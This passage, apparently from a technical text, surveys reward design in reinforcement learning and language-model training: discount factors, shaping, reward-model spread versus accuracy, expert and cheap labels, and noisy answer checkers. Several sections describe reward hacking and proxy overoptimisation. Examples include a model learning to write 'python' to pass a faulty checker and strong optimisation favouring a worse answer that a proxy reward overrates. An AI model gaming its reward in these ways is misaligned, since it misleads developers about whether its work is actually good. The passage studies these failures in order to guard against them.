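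They then restricted the policy directly, by limiting its size, on a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land gently. They trained a neural network on 40,000 recorded episodes to predict the craft's motion, and optimised policies of different sizes against its predictions. Performance under these predictions kept improving with policy size, but performance in the simulator itself fell once the policy had more than about 250 internal units. The learned model acted as a proxy here, and more flexible policies were better at exploiting its errors.

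A shorter horizon can also help when an agent observes its situation poorly. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents at each of five discount factors to balance a pole on a cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate sensor noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. They suggest that an agent has less use for a long plan when it can't tell similar situations apart. A tutor that sees pupils' answers but not their reasoning may have the same problem, though a pole-balancing experiment is only weak evidence about teaching.

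A single discount factor is crude when data are plentiful in some situations and scarce in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much the model's errors accumulate around each situation and sets the planning horizon to suit. The method learned faster than methods without this adjustment.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty

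Statisticians usually prevent overfitting by adding a penalty for extreme estimates, a technique known as regularisation. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a common family of algorithms a lower discount factor does exactly this. These algorithms, known as temporal-difference methods, keep an estimate V(s) of the return from each situation s. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, they change V(s) in proportion to

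r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Multiplying this by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

The first three parts are the ordinary update at the evaluation discount factor γₑ, with the reward scaled up. The last part pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty of λV(s)² would, where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). With γₑ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the rewards are 10% larger. If the learning rate for the penalised update is reduced by the same factor of 1.1, it produces the same estimates at every step as training at γ.

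The equivalence also shows a weakness of lowering the discount factor. The penalty applies each time the agent visits a situation, so it acts most strongly on the situations with the most data, which need it least. If a tutoring agent has seen thousands of average pupils and a dozen who can't read well, a lower discount factor does little to constrain its estimates for the poor readers.

Amit and colleagues tested lower discount factors on 1,000 small random grid worlds. This helped more when there were fewer data, when the data covered the situations evenly, and when mixing was slow. Slow mixing means that the agent's position depends for a long time on where it started. This makes a short record unrepresentative, which increases the noise. But it can also make a short horizon more harmful, because early actions then have longer effects. The experiment on mixing only estimated the returns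 of a fixed policy, so it didn't measure that harm.

On simulated robots, discount factors around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps. The results varied widely between robots. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights sometimes helped more than a lower discount factor and sometimes less, so Amit and colleagues recommend testing several values for each task and amount of data.

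*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied training on a fixed dataset, without trying new actions. On a random grid with 900 states, it found that a lower discount factor significantly reduced the error in estimated returns. The effect mattered more when those estimates were poor, for example because the dataset was small or left out many actions.

### Three ways to restrain a planner

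Developers who work from fixed records can restrain the planner in other ways, and Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare three of them. All three can be written as changes to the estimated chances of moving from one situation to another. With probability 1 − ε the planner trusts the estimates, and with probability ε it assumes something else:

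- With a lower discount factor, it assumes that the process ends.
- With a uniform prior, it assumes a jump to a situation chosen at random.
- With random-action planning, it assumes that the agent takes a random action.

Rathnam and colleagues prove that a uniform prior on transitions leads to the same best policy as a lower discount factor if every action has the same amount of data. The prior acts like a probability ε of jumping to a random state. Such a jump has the same average value whatever the agent did before it, so it can't change which action is best. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to an ε of about 9%.

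They expected the uniform prior to suit problems in which most states connect to one another, and the lower discount factor to suit a choice between a small near reward and a large distant one. They expected random-action planning to suit a walk along a cliff. These predictions held when the data came from random actions, although the difference was small in the problem with highly connected states. When more of the recorded actions came from the best policy, a different method became best on the cliff walk, and none of the three methods still helped in the problem with two rewards.

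The researchers had also expected methods that adjust to the amount of data for each action to do better on uneven records, but the results were inconclusive. More accurate estimates of the environment didn't reliably produce better policies. Because the comparison used only three small test problems, its main lesson is that developers should consider how their records were collected. A school's records come from teachers who mostly choose sensible lessons, so the tutor's developers can't assume that results from random data apply to those records.

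### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of training reward into an optimisation problem of its own. The designers have a score for the agent's whole history and a set of rewards they could give it. They look for

r* = the reward r that gives the highest average score when the agent learns from r

The best reward to train on depends on the agent as well as on the designers' goal. If the set of candidate rewards includes the designers' own score, the best reward in the set can't do worse than that score, and for a limited agent it may do better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used altered rewards specifically to compensate for limits such as shallow planning.

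In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The designers' score counted only the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried many rewards, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one rated being hungry but not thirsty above being both, although thirst played no part in the score. Agents trained on it scored higher than agents trained on hunger alone.

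An agent with unlimited experience would learn that drinking makes it possible to eat. An agent with a short life benefits from an immediate bonus for drinking. But the bonus has to be the right size, because an agent that gets more reward for drinking than for eating will stay beside the water. If the designers later give the agent a better learning algorithm, they have to choose the reward again, because the old one compensated for a weakness the agent no longer has.

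### Learning how far to trust a hint

Trying every reward in turn is too slow for large problems. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, build on the same idea with a method that learns how to combine the true reward with a designer's hints. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

training reward = φ₁ + φ₂ × true reward + φ₃ × hint

An inner procedure trains the policy on this sum. An outer procedure measures the policy's true return and adjusts the weights φ to increase it. The weights can differ from one situation to another. If the hints mislead the policy, the outer procedure can set φ₃ to zero or make it negative. The outer procedure also learns the discount factor, with a small penalty on high values. This penalty favours training rewards that promptly indicate which action is good.

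Gupta and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole, where the maximum score is 500, and on driving an underpowered car up a hill. The partly useful hints for the car rewarded high speed. All the other hints rewarded actions that matched either a known good policy or a known bad one.

| Method | Pole, good hints | Pole, bad hints | Car, partly useful hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487 | 476 | 0.90 |
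| True reward plus hint | 499 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 |

Simply adding the hint was slightly better when the hint was good and much worse when it was bad. The last row looks odd because these hints depended on the agent's actions, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only potentials that depend on the state. An agent that followed a good hint at every step received a negative extra reward, γ times the hint minus the hint, so training discouraged good actions. For the same reason, it discouraged actions that followed a bad hint.

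The learned combination is the safest choice when nobody knows how good a hint is, but it needs enough measurements of the true return to show whether the hint helps. These measurements are easy to collect in a simulator, whereas the tutor's developers would need yearly marks for each adjustment.

In the thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) considers a teacher who knows the best policy and designs rewards that help a learner reach it sooner. In one version, the teacher adapts the rewards to what the learner can currently do. Such a teacher is rarely available for a task nobody has solved, so Devidze also develops a method by which the agent designs its own rewards.

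### Reward clipping in DQN

DQN, an agent that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from screen images. It used the same algorithm and settings for all of them, although a single success brought one point in some games and hundreds in others. DeepMind therefore clipped the rewards during training, counting any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. They still evaluated the trained agent by the actual game score.

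Clipping the rewards kept updates similar in size across games, so one learning rate worked for all of them. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. However, clipping also prevented the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones, as its developers acknowledged.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost eaten after a power pill is worth 200. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1. DeepMind later reported that an agent trained on clipped rewards ate pellets but did not chase ghosts. When the company replaced clipping with a method that rescales rewards automatically, the agent chased ghosts and scored higher.

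More play would not have corrected this mistake, because the clipped reward contains no information about the difference. Clipping was reasonable while no other method kept learning stable across so many games, and DeepMind could drop it once another method did.

### Staged objectives in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five that typically lasts about 45 minutes, and defeated the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI changed two parts of the objective during training, and Amit and colleagues cite the system as a large-scale example of raising the discount factor over time.

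In the run that OpenAI described in 2018, the discount factor rose from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the delay at which a reward lost half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at the higher value, victory at the end of a 45-minute game would have only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start, so the system still depended on intermediate rewards for things such as gold and kills.

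OpenAI also changed how the five players shared their rewards. Each player received

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

and τ rose from 0 to 1 during training. If one player earned 10 points and the others nothing, that player received all 10 at the start, while every player received 2 at the end. A low τ made it easier for each player to learn what its own actions achieved, because its reward didn't include the luck of four teammates. A high τ encouraged players to make sacrifices that helped the team.

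The system first trained on an objective that favoured each player's own short-term reward. This gave a clearer signal for basic skills but little incentive to learn long plans or cooperation until the objective changed. Unlike the bias from clipping, this bias mostly disappeared before training ended, although players could have kept selfish habits from the early stages.

The win doesn't show how much the staging contributed, since OpenAI also used an enormous amount of computing power. The evidence for the intermediate rewards is clearer. In the one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI found that a system rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than its best system and ended up weaker.

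### Choosing the alteration with held-out true rewards

None of these results gives a formula for the right discount factor or bonus, so developers have to test candidates on data kept out of training. Jiang and colleagues divided their data into three parts, planned with two, evaluated on the third, and rotated the parts. No fixed discount factor was best at every sample size, but the value chosen in this way came close to the best one at each size. The same approach works for an altered reward:

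1. Fix the true reward and the evaluation discount factor, and leave them unchanged throughout.
2. Divide the records by pupil or by complete run, so that lessons from one pupil don't appear in both training and evaluation.
3. Train one policy for each candidate, such as discount factors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Include the unaltered objective among the candidates.
4. Score every policy on the held-out records by the true reward, at the evaluation discount factor.
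5. Choose the best candidate, then measure it again on records that played no part in the choice, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.
6. Repeat the comparison when the amount of data has grown substantially or the learning algorithm has changed.

Step 4 is the hardest, because the held-out records come from lessons that somebody else chose. Jiang and colleagues estimate a second model of the environment from the held-out data and evaluate the policy in that model. They warn that a small held-out set gives biased results, because it may contain too few of the chance events that occur in reality. This can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is. A small trial with real pupils avoids this problem but costs more.

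If two candidates score about the same and more data will arrive, the one closer to the true objective is usually the better choice. The developers have less reason to prefer it if no more data will arrive.

The developers can tell whether an alteration is too strong by comparing each policy's true reward on the training records with its true reward on the held-out ones. Suppose the results are as follows:

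| Discount factor | Average mark, training records | Average mark, held-out records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68 | 67 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 78 | 66 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy scores 12 marks lower on new pupils than on those in the records, which suggests that it has overfitted to chance patterns in the records. At 0.8, the gap is only one mark, but the policy does poorly on both sets. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 improves the held-out result by 3 marks, which indicates that 0.8 restricts the policy too much. If the developers add another year of pupils and the policy trained at 0.8 still scores about 67 while the others improve, bias rather than noise is limiting its score.

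## Training language models on learned rewards and cheap labels

The tutor also has to write its explanations. Suppose the developers use a language model for this. Teachers can't read every draft during training, so the developers fit a reward model to a sample of teachers' choices between drafts and train the language model on its scores. When training is short, a less accurate reward model can produce a better language model than a more accurate one. Accuracy here is the share of pairs of outputs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Most benchmarks for reward models report it, and it is the obvious criterion for choosing between several reward models.

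### Why a small reward spread slows training

The usual training objective is

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

where λ sets how strongly the training penalises moving away from the reference policy. In the simplest kind of policy, each possible output has its own adjustable number, and raising that number makes the output more likely. The slope of the average reward with respect to the number for output y is

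π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

Here π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. An output contributes little to the slope if it is rare or if its reward is close to the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the likely outputs have rewards close to the average and the others are rare, so the objective is almost flat.

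In the earlier example of four equally likely lessons, scores of 70, 70, 71 and 71 give slopes of −0.125 for the first two lessons and 0.125 for the other two. Scores of 50, 60, 80 and 90 give slopes ranging from −5 to 5, and the objective as a whole is about 32 times as steep.

Razin and colleagues prove that when the reward spread is small, the slope starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives, which determine how fast it changes, are also small. Training time therefore has the lower limit described earlier, proportional to the spread to the power −1/3. This limit applies to improvement in the true reward as well as in the proxy.

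High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a reward model ranks every lesson correctly, but gives scores between 70.00 and 70.01 to all the lessons the tutor commonly writes, and higher scores only to lessons the tutor would write once in a million attempts. Razin and colleagues prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward of this kind can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount.

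They also prove the opposite extreme, that a reward can rank almost every pair wrongly and still train the policy quickly if it places one good output far above everything else. With 1,000 possible outputs, such a reward may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training time is then at most proportional to 1/π(y), where y is the good output, so this limit guarantees fast training only if the policy already produces y now and then. The proofs of these two extremes cover only the simple kind of policy described above, whereas the lower limit on training time covers language models generally.

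In the theorems, a reward with a larger spread helps because each training step moves the policy further. This speeds up optimisation but does not reduce noise, because the theorems assume that the training algorithm knows the slope exactly, which leaves no sampling noise to reduce. The morning quiz, by contrast, helped the tutor's developers by giving a more precise estimate from the same number of pupils.

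Noise makes a flat objective harder to climb in practice, because random error in the estimated slope can easily exceed the slope. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the error by ten too. When Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, their results didn't change.

The choice of reward model also depends on how developers use it. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, so only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. In policy-gradient training, the gaps between scores matter too. A reward model may clearly separate one language model's outputs but give another's nearly identical scores, so the two language models may need different reward models.

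### When a proxy beat the true reward

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The proxies differed in how many of these comparisons were between the policy's own outputs, with the rest coming from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM, which kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together.

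| Training reward | Reward spread | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

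The policy was trained on each reward for six epochs, or passes through the training prompts. Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. The proxies lost this advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could then fall, as overoptimisation would predict.

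After one epoch, the correlation between a reward's spread and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.40 for accuracy, averaged over the two sets of outputs, and 0.94 for the average of spread and accuracy. These figures come from about half a dozen rewards, including one whose spread Razin and colleagues had deliberately reduced. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement.

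Spread alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, one had the largest spread for every starting policy. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models.

The largest reward model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters and the largest policy had about 3 billion, which is small by current standards. Another model served as the true reward, so the results are evidence about how optimisation proceeds rather than about what people prefer. They still give developers a reason to compare an early proxy run with an early run on the true reward when both are available. The proxy may give better results if training must be short, but there is less reason to use it if training can continue for much longer.

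### Combining cheap labels with a few expert ones

A reward model needs labels, and good labels are expensive. The tutor's developers might get 500 comparisons from experienced teachers and 50,000 from trainees. If they pool them, the trainees' opinions will dominate. If they use only the trainees' comparisons, the model will learn only what trainees prefer, however many comparisons they collect.

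Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, ask when cheap labels reduce the number of expert labels needed. In their example, a student doctor and an experienced doctor assess three patients. The first two are in their twenties and have morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and recommends painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test because a morning headache can have a serious cause. The third patient is 40 and has a fever, nausea and back pain. The doctors disagree about this patient's treatment too, but both see that the case differs from the first two.

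Zhu and colleagues treat each doctor as a policy that gives every case a probability distribution over possible answers. They prove that the student's labels help under four conditions:

- **The same groupings.** Two cases get the same distribution of answers from the student exactly when they get the same distribution from the expert.
- **A wide enough range.** Every distribution of answers that the expert would give is one that the student gives to some case, though perhaps to the wrong patient.
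- **A compact description.** A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all the distributions of answers that the student gives.
- **No sudden jumps.** If the student gives two cases similar answers, the expert's answers to them can't be very different.

Under these conditions, the expert's policy equals the student's policy with a small correction in the middle. A model first learns from the cheap labels how to map a case to D coordinates and those coordinates to an answer. The developers then freeze both mappings and use the expert labels to train only an adapter, which converts each case's student coordinates into the expert's.

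The first condition makes the adapter possible. If the student gives two cases the same coordinates, the adapter must give them the same answer, so it can't restore a distinction the student never made. This condition is demanding. In the doctors' example, a student who blames stress for every headache, whatever time of day it starts, fails it because the expert treats morning headaches differently.

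Zhu and colleagues say that crowd workers without medical training would probably break the first condition, because they don't know which symptoms matter. The second condition is also doubtful, since these workers may never give some kinds of correct advice. Whether the third holds depends mainly on the subject, since medical advice is a small part of everything a language model could write. Zhu and colleagues say that crowd labels don't meet the fourth. For the tutor, trainee teachers are therefore a better source of cheap labels than anonymous raters. A trainee may choose the wrong remedy for a pupil who expands 3(x + 2) as 3x + 2, but will usually see that this pupil has a different problem from one who makes an arithmetic slip.

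Cheap labels greatly reduce the number of expert labels in the theoretical guarantee. With them, that number grows roughly as (c√D/ε) to the power D, where D is the number of coordinates, ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. If c√D/ε were 100, this factor would be a million for three coordinates and 10²⁰ for ten. Without cheap labels, the guarantee depends in the same way on the much larger number of coordinates needed to describe the cases themselves. But both guarantees give a number of labels that is sufficient and may be more than necessary, so comparing them doesn't show how many labels a real project would save. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has learned the student's policy perfectly.

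There is little experimental evidence for the method. The 2024 preprint contained no experiments and described them as ongoing work. In the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, Zhu and colleagues claim proofs and a way to adapt existing models, but no experimental result. Their conference poster adds one synthetic example, in which each case is a list of five random numbers with three possible answers. The proxy policy is a blurred copy of the true one. If an expert would give the answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy would give them with probabilities of about 49%, 31% and 20%. This proxy meets the conditions by construction, so the example can't show how often real raters meet them.

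### Rewarding each step or only the result

Developers can also change what each label covers. If a mathematics tutor's worked solution has 20 steps, outcome supervision uses one label to score the whole solution, while process supervision labels each step, which takes far more human effort.

The usual argument for labelling individual steps is that the labels are less noisy than a score for the whole solution. If each step in a 20-step solution adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the final score, the total error has a standard deviation of about 4.5, which can easily hide one step's contribution. Step labels also show where a mistake occurs, and they expose solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

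Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the statistical gap is smaller than this argument suggests. They divide a set of solutions with total scores into two halves. On the first half, they look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, choosing the ones with the smallest squared error. They use these estimates to fill in step rewards for the second half, and can then apply any method designed for step labels. For any policy, the error in its estimated average return is at most proportional to

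H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The bound requires one of the candidates to be the true reward. Its dependence on H is mild by the standards of this theory but not negligible. Going from 10 steps to 40 makes the bound eight times as large, and the developers would need 64 times as many scored solutions to compensate.

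C measures how well the old solutions cover what a new policy would do. Each combination of situation and action has one probability of occurring under the new policy and another under the policy that produced the data. C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second across all combinations. The guarantee for a trained policy requires C to be bounded for every policy that training might select.

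Earlier arguments that outcome labels are much worse used the same ratio but calculated it for whole solutions, where it can be far larger. Suppose one of two methods was chosen with equal probability at each of the 20 steps in the recorded solutions, and the new policy always chooses the first. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, the ratio is 2 at every step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole solution.

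Language models don't fit this favourable case well. If the situation at each step includes all the text written so far, the last step's ratio equals the ratio for the whole solution, and C is also about a million. The comparison still holds, because standard guarantees for step labels need the same coverage. But then neither kind of label has a useful guarantee unless the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data.

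Jia and colleagues also give a way to calculate step rewards when developers can sample many completions from any point in a solution. The reward for a step should be its advantage, which is the expected final score after the step minus the expected final score just before it. This is safe for the same reason as potential-based shaping, with the expected final score as the potential. Using the expected final score as the reward at each step can lead to a worse policy, because it repeatedly rewards the model for already being in a good position.

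Learned step rewards also introduce errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of step judgements, are wrong. In one experiment, a model trained on a step-level reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when the researchers rephrased its answers, so a large part of the gain came from wording. Developers who have reliable final answers therefore have good reason to try outcome labels first and collect step labels only if the results are poor or the reasoning itself matters.

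### Random and wrong rewards in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with an answer key, which seems an easy way to avoid learned rewards. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can also corrupt the reward deliberately and measure the effect on true accuracy.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math models on rewards unrelated to good reasoning. Some rewards were random, some depended only on the answer's format, and others favoured incorrect answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that the models still improved substantially on standard tests such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

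A reward set by coin toss contains no information about which answer is right. The training algorithm typically draws several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With random rewards, correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to beat the average, so any systematic improvement must have another source. One candidate is clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change an answer's probability. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training on random rewards with clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The paper also notes that Qwen-Math's scores depend heavily on how the prompt is formatted, which makes the size of any gain hard to interpret.

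Others suspect that the models had seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training leads the model to recall memorised answers instead of working them out. If so, the higher test score doesn't reflect better mathematical ability, and a fair test would need problems written after the model's original training.

Recalling the training questions can't explain every such result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open language model, with random rewards on strings of random symbols. When the symbols came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. The model had no real question to recall during training. The paper's explanation is that the instruction drew out mathematical behaviour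 the model could already produce, and some of the random updates reinforced it.

Both explanations can be right, for different models or for different parts of a gain. Either way, a rise in test scores is poor evidence that the training reward was good. A model may improve because training made it use an ability it already had, and a quite different reward might have done the same.

### Imperfect checkers

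Real answer checkers make mistakes in both directions. A false negative rejects a correct answer, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A false positive accepts a wrong one. If these errors are random, the average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate for a correct answer and equals the false-positive rate for a wrong one. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

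Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward removes the part that correct and wrong answers share, which leaves a signal proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. When J is positive, noise mainly changes how long learning takes. Rewards assigned by coin toss have a J of zero, so on this theory a model can't learn from them which answers are right.

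On MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If the theory covered everything that affects training, both checkers would train a model successfully, but the second would take longer.

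The experiments they collect only partly support this. The scores in the table are percentages, except in the two rows for programs, where the scores come from that experiment's own test.

| Error in the training reward | Task | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Correct answers rejected by a rule-based checker | Mathematics | 51.8 | 54.5 |
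| Random errors with J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | Programs | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random errors with J = 0.3, mostly false positives | Programs | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Any answer containing "python" accepted | Arithmetic | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500, so it kept most of its improvement with a J of only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts that a J of 0.4 only slows learning. The theory also predicts the same result for both program rows, but false positives did more harm.

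*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested noisy rewards for programming. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for all answers in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors from a real checker were more serious. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The title therefore fits some artificial noise but overstates how well weak checkers work.

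The "python" row shows why the error rate alone is a poor guide, since a model can learn to write a word that always earns a reward but can't learn to trigger a random error. The developers would see training reward rise while the model gave almost no correct answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that training records generally can't be used to identify wrong answers that the checker accepted, because the records contain only the checker's verdict. Moya, Thornley and Lin add audits, in which a more reliable source judges some of the answers, and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

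### What to measure before choosing

The developers should first measure accuracy on outputs from the policy they are about to train, using the prompts they will train on. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate of the five proxies on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. For the tutor, this means sampling pairs of its explanations and asking experienced teachers to choose between them. When the teachers disagree, the developers also need to record whose choice counts as correct.

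With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a reward model with 66% accuracy from one with 59%, but not from one with 64%. Testing the candidates on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise because the difficult cases are the same for each.

If a checker only accepts or rejects answers, developers need to measure its false positives and false negatives separately and break the results down by difficulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A small audit can also miss rare errors. If teachers examine 100 accepted explanations and find none wrong, about 3% of all accepted explanations could still be wrong, and training might make such errors much more common.

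The measurements go out of date as the policy changes. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that another checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%. If that checker also rejected 10% of correct answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

Measuring reward spread needs no expert labels. The developers draw perhaps ten explanations for each of several hundred prompts, score them with every candidate reward, and put the scores on a common scale. For each candidate, they then calculate the variance of the scores within each prompt and average it across prompts. They ignore differences between prompts, because a high score for every explanation of an easy topic doesn't help the model choose among them.

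A reward's variance can overstate how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones, because random errors also add variance. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, and a checker rejects 30% of the correct answers and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The scores have a variance of about 0.25, the same as with a perfect checker, but only about a quarter of it comes from the difference between correct and wrong answers, and the rest is noise. Developers therefore have to consider the checker's accuracy along with the variance.

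The developers have a limited number of expert labels for comparing reward models, correcting the cheap labels and running a final test. If they have 600 and use 400 to compare reward models, only 200 remain for the other two tasks. They can use a few of these to check the first of Zhu and colleagues' conditions, by finding pupils whom experienced teachers would treat differently and seeing whether the trainees' choices also differ. If the trainees' choices don't differ, more comparisons from trainees won't help with those pupils.

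A short trial can then compare the remaining candidate rewards with a random reward, using the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. Teachers judge samples from each trained model without knowing which reward produced them. If a candidate improves the explanations no more than the random reward does, the trial gives no evidence that its scores caused the improvement.

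## Judging whether an optimiser will exploit the bias

A reward that does well in a short trial may still have errors that longer training would exploit. Tests on ordinary outputs measure the average size of the errors. But training and search favour the outputs with the highest scores, and those scores are more likely than the rest to be too high.

### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose the tutor drafts 16 lessons on each topic and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Each draft has a one-in-ten chance that its score is far too high. The chance that all 16 scores are sound is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, the reward model badly overrates at least one draft, and the tutor tends to keep an overrated one.

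Suppose the drafts' true values are normally distributed around 60 marks with a standard deviation of 5. The reward model scores nine drafts in ten correctly and one in ten 20 marks too high. Its scores are only 2 marks too high on average across all drafts, but about 16 marks too high on average for the drafts that win. The winning drafts' true values average about 63.6 marks, compared with 68.8 if the scores were accurate.

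Selection still helps a little here, because the errors affect good and bad drafts alike. The errors do distort selection, since they differ between drafts on the same topic. If the reward model overrated every draft on fractions by the same amount and none on equations, selection would still pick the best draft on each topic.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which selection is worse than no selection. A language model can answer a question in three ways. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy reward puts 60% of its weight on true quality and 40% on a spurious feature that raters happened to reward.

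| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer 3 is the worst answer but has the highest proxy reward. It is rare before training, so the proxy looks good at that stage, and its correlation with true quality is 0.88. Gans shows that under strong enough optimisation the model gives answer 3 almost every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

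We can calculate the path between these two points from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure.

| λ | Probability of answer 3 | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
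|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

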